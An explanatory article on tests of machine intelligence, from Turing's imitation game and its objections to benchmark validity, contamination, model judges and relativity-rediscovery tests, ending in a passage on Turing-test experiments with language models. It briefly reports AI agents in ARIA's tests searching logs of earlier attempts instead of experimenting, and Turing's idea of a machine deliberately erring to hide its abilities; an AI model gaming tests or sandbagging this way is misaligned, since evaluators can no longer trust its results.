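# Tests of machine intelligence, from the Turing test to rediscovering special relativity

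## What a test of machine intelligence is, and how language models are tested

A test of machine intelligence is a task that people set for a machine to judge whether, or how far, it is intelligent. The best known is the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In it, a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a human. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could reach general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Other versions of this test aim at special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, and need a machine that has learned nothing written after about 1904.

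### Behaviour, scores and validity

Both proposals are behavioural tests, in which the examiner looks at what the machine does and ignores how it does it. Their advantage is that nobody has to settle what thinking is before testing for it. But in 1956, six years after Turing's paper, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a very simple machine could pass a conversation test if it held an astronomically large table of stored replies, covering every conversation that might occur in the time allowed. No one could build such a table, but the example shows that the same behaviour can have very different causes, which a test of behaviour alone may not distinguish.

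A small-scale version of this problem occurs in schools. Suppose a pupil gets a chemistry exam paper the night before the exam and memorizes the answers. Her score of 95% is real, since she did write those answers, but her teacher would be wrong to conclude from it that she understands chemistry.

Her score lacks validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes the term "construct validity" from psychology and uses it for how far a score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. The paper studies benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, and splits each one into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer sheet. Someone who treats a GSM8K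 score as a measure of reasoning assumes both that the word problems test reasoning and that exact matches show how well a system answers them.

Researchers often don't defend those links. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity. Most defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the definition of "intelligence" is especially contested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly criticizes AI researchers for mostly reporting a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself. Exams written for people are also harder to interpret when a machine takes them. According to an essay from the University of Sydney (2026), a good result in the bar exam reasonably predicts a competent lawyer. That prediction rests on long experience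 of human candidates, who have many other abilities that the exam doesn't test. A machine with the same mark may not have those abilities.

Scores can also be too low. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The answer sheet had (√6/18)P, which is equal, but the scoring program gave no credit. After the auditors fixed the grading and removed faulty questions, the model's score on that benchmark rose from 26.5% to 90.2%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by experts, it rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The second rise deserves more caution, because it came almost entirely from dropping 86 of the 202 questions, and the auditors had looked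 for faults only among questions the model failed. Any faulty question that the model got right by luck stayed in.

### How a language model is made

Most machines that now take such tests are language models, programs trained on text to predict the next piece of text. These pieces are called tokens, and they are usually words or parts of words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words.

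The model contains a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. At each step of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the actual next token. If the model gave that token probability p, its error is −log₂ p, which is one bit for a probability of a half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. The program slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. No one writes in any facts or rules of grammar. Any ability the model has with Maxwell's equations comes from adjusting the parameters in this way, which made text about the equations easier to predict.

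Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, that is about 40 billion words, more than anyone could read in many lifetimes, but it is still a small training set for a language model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe today's training sets as having billions or trillions of examples.

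This first stage of training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a physics question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions or to reason. Developers train it on sample questions with good answers, or let it produce answers and reward the better ones. Many recent models also learn in post-training to write out intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues note that this has helped most in mathematics, coding and science.

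To test the finished model, an examiner writes a prompt, the text that the model receives and responds to. Small changes in its wording can change the response. Somebody then has to mark the answer. Exact matching takes little time or money, and Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed. But it can fail even on a short formula, as the rope question shows, and it is useless for a page of argument about the nature of light. Human experts can mark such a page, but this takes time and money. The usual substitute is a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers.

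Language models used as judges have biases, including a tendency to favour an answer because of its position. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), eight models compared pairs of answers, then compared the same pairs in reverse order. The weakest judge changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and one of the strongest did so in 14.7%. Taking a majority vote among several judges had limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that even judges that repeatedly give the same verdict often have a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. In a test about relativity, a judge that has learned modern physics could also read Einstein's idea into a vague answer that only sounds like it, and a human judge could do the same.

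### Knowledge cutoffs and contamination

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date up to which its training data is meant to run. For a commercial model, this is roughly when the developer stopped collecting text. Researchers can also choose a much earlier cutoff and train a model from scratch only on text written before it, which produces a historical language model such as TypewriterLM. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models of this kind, lists others, including the Ranke-4B family, whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946.

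The cutoff date describes what the builders intended, and asking the model can't confirm it, because a base model will simply produce a likely continuation of the question. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which concerns a model of classical Chinese, therefore checks the cutoff by comparing how well the model predicts text about events after 1840 with how well it predicts text about events up to 1820. Post-training can also bring in later material, since somebody today has to produce the sample answers. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by restricting those answers to vocabulary from their historical documents.

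Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is usually unintentional, because developers collect text from all over the internet, which includes the tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions too, and lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions among the sources of contamination. Filters that search for matching strings of words can miss all of these. Contamination is far harder to avoid when the test is to rediscover special relativity, because textbooks, popular books and encyclopaedias have explained the theory for a century.

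A machine can also find the answers during the test. ARIA (2026), a British research-funding agency, set AI agents (models that can act through software tools) to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, when the logs of previous attempts were visible, agents sometimes searched them instead of experimenting. This damages the score's validity in the same way contamination does, even though nothing had entered the training data.

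### Recall, problem solving and new concepts

Tests can require recall, problem solving or concept formation, and relativity can supply an example of each. A recall question might be "What happens to a moving clock, according to special relativity?" The answer is that it runs slow. A problem might be "A clock flies past at 60% of the speed of light. How much time passes for you while it ticks off one hour?" The solver has to find the right formula, 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and substitute 0.6 for v/c. This gives a factor of 1.25, so the answer is an hour and a quarter. A test of concept formation would give the machine the physics of 1904, including its unexplained results and competing theories, without mentioning slow clocks. The machine would have to come up with the idea that time itself depends on the observer's motion.

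In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the last of these requires abduction, which he thinks language models lack. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, which applies a rule to a case, induction, which draws a rule from many cases, and abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. His example is general relativity. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and he could not have deduced his starting assumptions, because deduction itself needs assumptions, so Zahavy concludes that they came from abduction. He grants that a language model could plausibly do the deductive work if given those assumptions, but he holds that it is "structurally incapable" of the jump to them. His argument is stronger on Einstein than on language models, because the fact that Einstein did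 not generalise from a large body of data is weak evidence about what a trained network can do. A relativity test is one way to find out.

The kind of ability a question tests depends on the model's training data as well as on the question. The problem about the clock tests recall if the training data contain that exercise. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary of their field, to make the answers harder to recall by name. But whoever writes the puzzle has already decided what needs explaining, and that decision may have been a large part of the original discovery. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made this point in a 2025 essay, arguing that science needs a B student who questions what everyone else missed more than an A+ student who can answer every question.

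A rediscovery test asks a system to reach a known discovery from the knowledge that preceded it. New discoveries would be free of contamination, but old ones are used mainly because examiners can mark the result against the finished theory. For special relativity, they can check whether the machine's equations are equivalent to Einstein's, which a century of experiments has shown to work.

Physicists may need years to test a new theory decisively. Mathematicians can check a proof straight away, but its correctness doesn't show how new its ideas are. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report, quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calling this a real conceptual advance, and adds that the system still drew together ideas already in the mathematical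 literature. Nobody disputes the result, but how much credit it deserves for originality remains open. Rediscovery tests avoid some of that argument because the answer is already known, so an examiner can mark it. However, the known answer also appears throughout the text used to train models.

### Timeline

- **1950:** Alan Turing proposes the imitation game.
- **Late 1970s:** Pat Langley's program BACON searches tables of measurements for the laws behind them.
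- **2014:** Judges at a contest on the 60th anniversary of Turing's death converse with chatbots, including one called Eugene Goostman.
- **2020:** MMLU sets multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects.
- **Early 2025:** Humanity's Last Exam collects expert questions meant to lie beyond the models of the day.
- **2025:** AInstein restates scientific discoveries as puzzles.
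- **February 2026:** Demis Hassabis proposes a relativity test with a 1911 cutoff.
- **2026:** Michael Hla puts the evidence behind relativity and quantum mechanics to a model trained on text from before 1900.
- **May 2026:** A detailed protocol for an "Einstein test" appears, with an expert committee to choose the discovery.
- **June 2026:** Luo and colleagues use 2,344 historical events to test TypewriterLM's competence and its 1913 cutoff.
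- **June 2026:** ARIA describes its tests of agents in worlds with hidden rules.
- **September 2026:** Ansari and colleagues publish their audit of six physics benchmarks.
- **October 2026:** *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines the checks that decide whether to accept a machine's discovery, using cases with nothing to discover.

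## Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" To answer it, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If he based those definitions on ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Within a paragraph, he replaces the question with one that people can answer by playing a parlour game.

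The idea of using conversation to tell people from machines predates Turing. In 1637 the philosopher René Descartes argued that a machine might utter words but could never reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. Turing probably had this in mind, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites archival evidence that he knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote his paper. Unlike Descartes, Turing expected some machines to succeed.

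### The rules

Turing first describes the game with three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another. C knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man by asking them questions. The man tries to make C get it wrong, and the woman tries to help C get it right. If C asks about hair, the man might claim that his longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman can insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can write the same thing. Everyone types, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't use voices or handwriting to identify the players.

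Turing then asks whether the interrogator, C, will decide wrongly as often when a machine takes the man's part as when a man and a woman play. He replaces the question "Can machines think?" with this comparison.

C may ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, C asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying that it never could write poetry. The player solves a small chess problem in 15 seconds. When asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not remark on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. The game therefore rewards a machine for hiding any ability that people lack.

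Read literally, the rules require the machine to pretend to be a woman, because it takes the man's role. Some scholars, including Susan Sterrett, defend this reading. *CS625 Turing Test*, a set of lecture slides from Texas A&M University, gives some reasons for it: the game then compares two deceivers, the machine could do better than the man, and the result depends less on the interrogator. For example, if a sharp interrogator catches the man 80% of the time and a careless one 55%, each rate is a fair standard for a machine facing the same interrogator.

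Most of the evidence suggests that Turing meant the machine to imitate a person of either sex. Later in the same paper, he gives the second player's part to a man. In a 1951 radio talk, he spoke of programming a machine to "imitate a brain", with no mention of women. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited these papers, concludes that the machine has to pass for a human, and that the man-woman game is there to help with scoring. He thinks the machine does well if interrogators misjudge it as often as they misjudge the man who imitates a woman.

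In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), Turing discussed the game on BBC radio with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing now described a jury that questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jurors, who should not be experts on machines. The jurors can ask or say anything, and the machine can use tricks such as pausing or misspelling words. Turing included real people so that jurors could not simply answer "machine" every time.

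Copeland thinks this version is worse than the original. Jurors determined not to be fooled tend to call everyone a machine, and in later contests they often did this to real people. In the original, an interrogator who calls one of the two players the machine has to accept the other as human, so being suspicious of both doesn't help.

### The forecast

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He thought this would take a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he was using and half of what he reckoned it would take to store the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

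Suppose that 100 interrogators each question the players for five minutes. The forecast comes true if no more than 70 of them are right. About 50 would be right if they all tossed coins. If 40 interrogators recognise the machine and the other 60 guess, about 30 of the guessers will be right by luck, which makes 70 correct answers in all, and the forecast still holds. Some commentators have misreported the figure as a prediction that machines would fool people 70% of the time. That would be a much stranger result, because interrogators would do worse than if they tossed coins.

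A handful of interrogators is too few to check such a forecast. A machine that fools only 20% of people has about a 32% chance of fooling three or more out of ten interrogators, and so seeming to reach the 30% mark. With 100 interrogators, its chance of fooling 30 or more is only about 1%.

Turing also did not say that 70% was the pass mark. He never fixed how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three ways of scoring it. Some writers use the figure from the forecast, some require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and some compare its results with those of the man-woman game. A machine could fulfil the 1950 forecast and still fail badly after an hour with a skilled questioner, and Turing was much more cautious about harder versions of the game. When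 Newman asked him on the radio how long it would be before a machine stood a chance "with no questions barred", he said at least 100 years, which means 2052 or later.

### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

How much passing the game would prove depends on what Turing meant the game to be. The cognitive scientist Robert French thought Turing was defining intelligence. In *The Turing Test*, French (2000) calls the game "a simple operational definition", which defines a thing by a procedure for detecting it. On this view, being intelligent would mean being able to pass the game.

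Turing did not intend the game as a definition of thinking. "I don't want to give a definition of thinking," he said on the radio, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* reports that several listeners complained to the BBC about the lack of one. His 1950 paper also rules out defining thinking as passing the game, because a thinking machine could fail. He points out that a man pretending to be a computer would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. In the same way, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that it fails the game.

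Turing called the game a "criterion". Copeland takes this to mean a sufficient condition, so anything that passes thinks, but something that fails might think too. He compares it to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, although some living people can't do it. Copeland thinks Turing needed only a modest version of the condition, in which nothing that could exist in our world would pass without thinking. A strict version would require that nothing we could even imagine would pass without thinking.

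The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours an even weaker reading, on which passing the test is evidence of intelligence. Each success makes it more probable that the machine is intelligent, by an amount that depends on the length and number of the games and the skill of the people in them. Later failures can lower that probability. This reading fits Turing's forecast, which he gave in percentages. It also seems the most useful way to treat real results, since a machine that fools three people out of ten for five minutes has clearly provided some evidence of intelligence, but not much. The drawback is that no single contest can settle whether a machine is intelligent.

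In the radio discussion, Turing said that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop calling the process thinking and regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work". Building on remarks like this one, some philosophers hold that a machine thinks if people in the game respond to it as a thinker. The game would then determine whether a machine thinks, rather than just provide evidence, but the answer could change as audiences became harder to impress.

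### Objections that Turing answered

Turing replied to nine objections. One came from a 1949 lecture in which Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. We could likewise be sure that another person thinks only by being that person, but we don't usually demand such proof from people.

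He then compared the game to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so memorized answers would soon fail. Passing such an exam is good evidence of understanding, in the sense of being able to use an idea, but much weaker evidence of feeling, which was half of Jefferson's complaint. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not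 think anyone had to solve that mystery before playing the game.

Another objection came from mathematical logic. Turing had helped prove that any digital computer built to answer questions will get some yes-or-no questions wrong or never answer them. An example is whether a certain machine, described in full and closely related to the one answering, will ever answer "yes" to anything. Some people took this as proof that the human mind can do what no machine can. Turing replied that nobody had shown that the mind is free of similar limits. In practice, an interrogator couldn't write such a question without detailed knowledge of the machine's program. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a paper from the same period, Turing adds that mathematicians' ability to find entirely new methods comes with a tendency to make occasional mistakes. A machine allowed to make mistakes might gain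 the same ability.

### Lady Lovelace's objection

The objection that matters most for tests of discovery came from Ada Lovelace in the 1840s. In her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing thought this was a fair description of the evidence she had, though it did not follow that machines could never originate anything. To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied by asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed his teachers planted, or come from applying well-known principles. This is a reasonable point about human originality, but it leaves open whether a machine can have even that much originality.

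Turing preferred a version of the objection in which a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it from experience. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to say that the creative act was his own, in noticing the surprise, and he answered that this is equally true when a person or a book surprises us. He thought the objection rested on a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, working out consequences would have no value.

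Turing gave a better reply in a 1951 radio talk. He agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but said we need not know what our orders will lead to, just as someone who plants a seed gets a plant without understanding how seeds germinate. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

Surprise alone is a low standard, because a programming error or a hardware fault can also surprise us. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues made this criticism in 2001 and proposed a "Lovelace test", which a machine passes only if its designers can't explain what it produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people originate something in almost every conversation by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and that the imitation game tests for this. It does, but a new sentence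 is much easier to produce than a new theory of time. The game is badly suited to testing whether a machine could produce such a theory, because the machine only has to match an ordinary person, who couldn't produce special relativity on request.

Turing suggested how a machine might form new concepts. In the discussion by Newman and colleagues, he imagined a program that combines words more or less at random and scores the combinations for merit. It might group rain, hail, snow and sleet together and arrive at the idea of precipitation. He agreed with Newman that this would be "shockingly slow", and he left open how the program would recognise a good combination. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, notes from a 1949 discussion in Manchester, Newman had earlier traced the dispute to a belief that machines can't do anything radically new. He thought that logic couldn't settle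 the matter and that people should investigate it by experiment.

### The child machine

Turing's fuller answer to Lovelace was a machine that learns. He also wanted a faster way to program a machine for the game. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that about sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the program if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a program like a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

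The experimenter would build one child machine, try to teach it, then change it and see whether the new version learned better. Turing likened the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected faster progress than in evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. The teacher would use rewards to make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments to make it less likely. Each reward or punishment carries at most one bit of information, so Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a symbolic language. He had tried to teach one such machine himself, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

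Developers now train language models in a broadly similar way, often with rewards. Turing also foresaw that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The main difference is that a language model learns mostly from an enormous amount of text that records thinking people have already done.

In *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing recognised that education could make a test worthless. Someone could plan the machine's lessons to build it into a form decided in advance, which he called "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. To prevent this, he proposed that a schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the machine's workings should teach it, while the mechanic who built it could repair it but take no part in the lessons. Contamination of training data with test material raises the same problem for language models, but Turing's safeguard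 against deliberate cheating wouldn't prevent it.

### Block's look-up machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block developed Shannon and McCarthy's objection about a table of stored replies. He imagined a creature, now known as Blockhead, that looks human and takes all its behaviour from a gigantic branching tree. At each moment it finds the branch that matches everything that has happened to it so far, and gives the response its programmers stored there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Block's verdict that the creature "has all of the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could behave exactly as you would for your whole life.

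A few philosophers reply that Blockhead does process information and might deserve some credit for it. Most people will probably agree with Block. If he is right, passing the game can't be the definition of thinking or a strictly sufficient condition for it, because something could conceivably pass without thinking.

The game can still provide evidence of thought, because a complete lookup table would be too large to build. Drew McDermott calculated in 2014 that a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Newman made a related point in the 1952 discussion. He said that one could write a routine in an hour or two to analyse every possible game of chess, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to run. When a real machine holds a long conversation, we can be sure that it isn't using a complete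 table. It may still be using some other method that falls short of thought, which the size of the table doesn't rule out.

The protection also depends on the conversation being open-ended. A machine could pass a written exam of 1,000 fixed questions using a table of only 1,000 entries, which would fit on any computer. Block's objection is therefore much stronger against a published list of questions than against the imitation game, its original target.

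### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks at the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters. The people outside read these as the answers of a fluent speaker, but the man understands none of the Chinese. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

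One common reply is that the man is only part of the system. A single nerve cell doesn't understand English either, and perhaps the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head, and would still not understand a word of Chinese. Other critics would put the program in a robot with cameras and other sensors, so that its symbols had some connection with the things they stand for. It is then much less obvious that nothing in the system understands.

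If Searle is right, the room would pass the game without understanding, so the game fails as a definition. Whether it still works as evidence is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the game could remain a good test if, in our world, no computer could simulate intelligence without having it. That was easier to argue when computers were poor at conversation. Language models now converse fluently, and the room alone does not settle whether their success is evidence of understanding, since only those who accept Searle's conclusion have to deny that it is.

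The argument also places no limit on what the room can do. Its answers in Chinese are as good as a fluent speaker's, and if it produced a correct new theory, physicists could use it even if nothing in the room understood it.

### French's argument from human experience

French objected in 1990 that the game tests for human intelligence in particular. He thought a skilled interrogator could expose any machine that had not lived a human life by asking about associations that people pick up without noticing. The interrogator might ask whether "Flugly" sounds like a good name for a teddy bear, or "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal. People from the same culture would tend to agree, French argued, and no programmer could write down all the associations behind their answers. He also suggested a test based on how people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, such as "butter" after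 "bread". The interrogator could measure recognition times in a sample of people and see which player matched them.

Copeland replies that measuring reaction times is against the rules, because the interrogator may only ask questions. The rating questions are within the rules, but they may be less reliable than French supposed. One philosopher writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy thinks "Flugly" would be a terrible name for a teddy bear. The encyclopedia entry also replies that a machine might be able to learn such associations as children do. Language models have made this reply stronger, because they have no experience of teddy bears but learn from text written by people who have these associations.

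French's argument counts against the game as a definition of intelligence, because an intelligent being with a different kind of life could fail it, as Turing had already accepted. For the same reason, failing is poor evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, especially if it failed on questions about cereal. But the argument doesn't weaken passing as evidence of intelligence. French himself thought that anything able to pass would be intelligent, and objected only that no machine would ever pass.

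## What happened when the imitation test was run

### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that the program looks for a keyword in what the user types, uses one rule to split the sentence around it, and uses another to build a reply from the pieces.

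If a user types "I am worried about my exams," ELIZA finds "I am", keeps the words after it, changes "my" to "your" and adds a stock opening to produce "How long have you been worried about your exams?" If the user answers that her father expects top marks, the word "father" may trigger "Tell me more about your family." If she then says it is raining, and no rule covers rain, the program gives a stock reply such as "Please go on." The rules work the same way on nonsense, so "I am a teapot" would produce "How long have you been a teapot?"

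Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules had ELIZA play a psychotherapist, who can keep asking questions without showing any knowledge of the world. Users still confided in it. Weizenbaum published the rules to prompt a reevaluation of the program, and wrote that "few programs ever needed it more". Later experimenters have used ELIZA to check their judges, since people who can't tell it from a human are unlikely to detect a more convincing program.

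PARRY, a program by the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, imitated a patient with paranoia. It stored levels of fear, anger and mistrust, and classed whatever the interviewer typed as hostile, friendly or neutral. Insults raised its anger level and threats its fear level, and it used the levels to pick replies from ready-made lists. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, had eight psychiatrists each interview PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without telling them that one was a program. They then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They also asked 100 computer scientists, who might be better at recognising a program, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right.

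Both groups did about as well as chance. But these judges could only read the interviews, and the interviewers had no reason to ask questions that would expose a machine. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts could do the interviewing themselves. In a later trial, ten psychiatrists did their own interviews, spending 30 to 60 minutes with each patient. Five of them correctly identified the program, but ten judges are too few to show much.

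The choice of a suspicious patient also helped PARRY. When an interviewer asked why people stared at him, PARRY replied "What about my looks?" This hardly answers the question, but such a patient might well type it. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by proposing a model of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. Shieber (1994) recounts this joke in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* and gives the name "PARRY's finesse" to choosing a character whose faults excuse the program's.

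### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, had seen the trick work when he refereed the first Loebner Prize contest, in Boston on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment, offered $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a human. *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) also describes a smaller cash prize and a bronze medal for the most human-like program each year.

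The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass an unrestricted test, so they let each contestant choose one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". They recruited ten judges with no special expertise in computing through a newspaper advertisement. Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people, ranked all eight from least to most human, and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were humans.

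In eight of their 60 verdicts on programs, the judges mistook the program for a human. Five of those eight mistakes were about Joseph Weintraub's program, which won that year's $1,500 prize. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so a reply that made no sense could pass as whimsy. When a judge accused it of being difficult, the program asked what made the judge think "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" Three judges also mistook a human, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. She was discussing Shakespeare, and at least one of them thought no human would know so much about him.

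Shieber argued that the rules had removed the main strength of Turing's game, the judge's freedom to ask anything. After the contest he asked Weintraub how he would show that his own program was a machine. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, a tactic the rules forbade. Shieber also thought the prize came far too early. He compared it to a yearly prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. The first winner would have springs on his shoes, and every later winner would have bigger springs, because nobody can invent the wing in a year. Loebner replied that the contest measured the state of the art. Shieber seems to have been right about where progress would come from, since the programs that later did well grew out of research on predicting text and owed little to the contest's chatbots.

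The organisers later dropped the limits on topics, but contestants kept inventing characters. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. At a 2014 contest in London, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its awkward English and gaps in its knowledge. After five-minute conversations, about a third of the judges took it for a human. That contest's organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test because it had exceeded the 30% implied by Turing's forecast.

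Even Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had bet $20,000 that a computer would pass the test by 2029, disagreed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he published a transcript and found the chatbot lacking.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began testing language models with a two-player game, in which a judge talks to one hidden partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed as human in 49.7% of games, while judges identified real people as human in only 66%. ELIZA passed in 22%, slightly more than GPT-3.5. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they told the model to act as a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made spelling mistakes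 and didn't take the game very seriously. GPT-4 then passed as human in 54% of games.

In the two-player game, the judge has no real human to compare the partner with and can call everyone a machine, as the jurors could in Turing's radio version. Jones and Bergen (2026) therefore returned to Turing's three players in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and released their first results in 2025. Other researchers had already run three-player games with older language models, and the judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

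Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a human and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. The researchers delayed the machine's messages so that it didn't type suspiciously fast.

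They tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to convince the judge it was human, and gave it facts that human players would know, such as recent news and how the chat window worked. The persona prompt also told it to be a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o got only the plain prompt, and ELIZA ran on its usual rules. After 1,023 rounds, the machines' win rates, meaning how often judges picked them as the human, were as follows.

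| Machine | Undergraduate judges | Prolific judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
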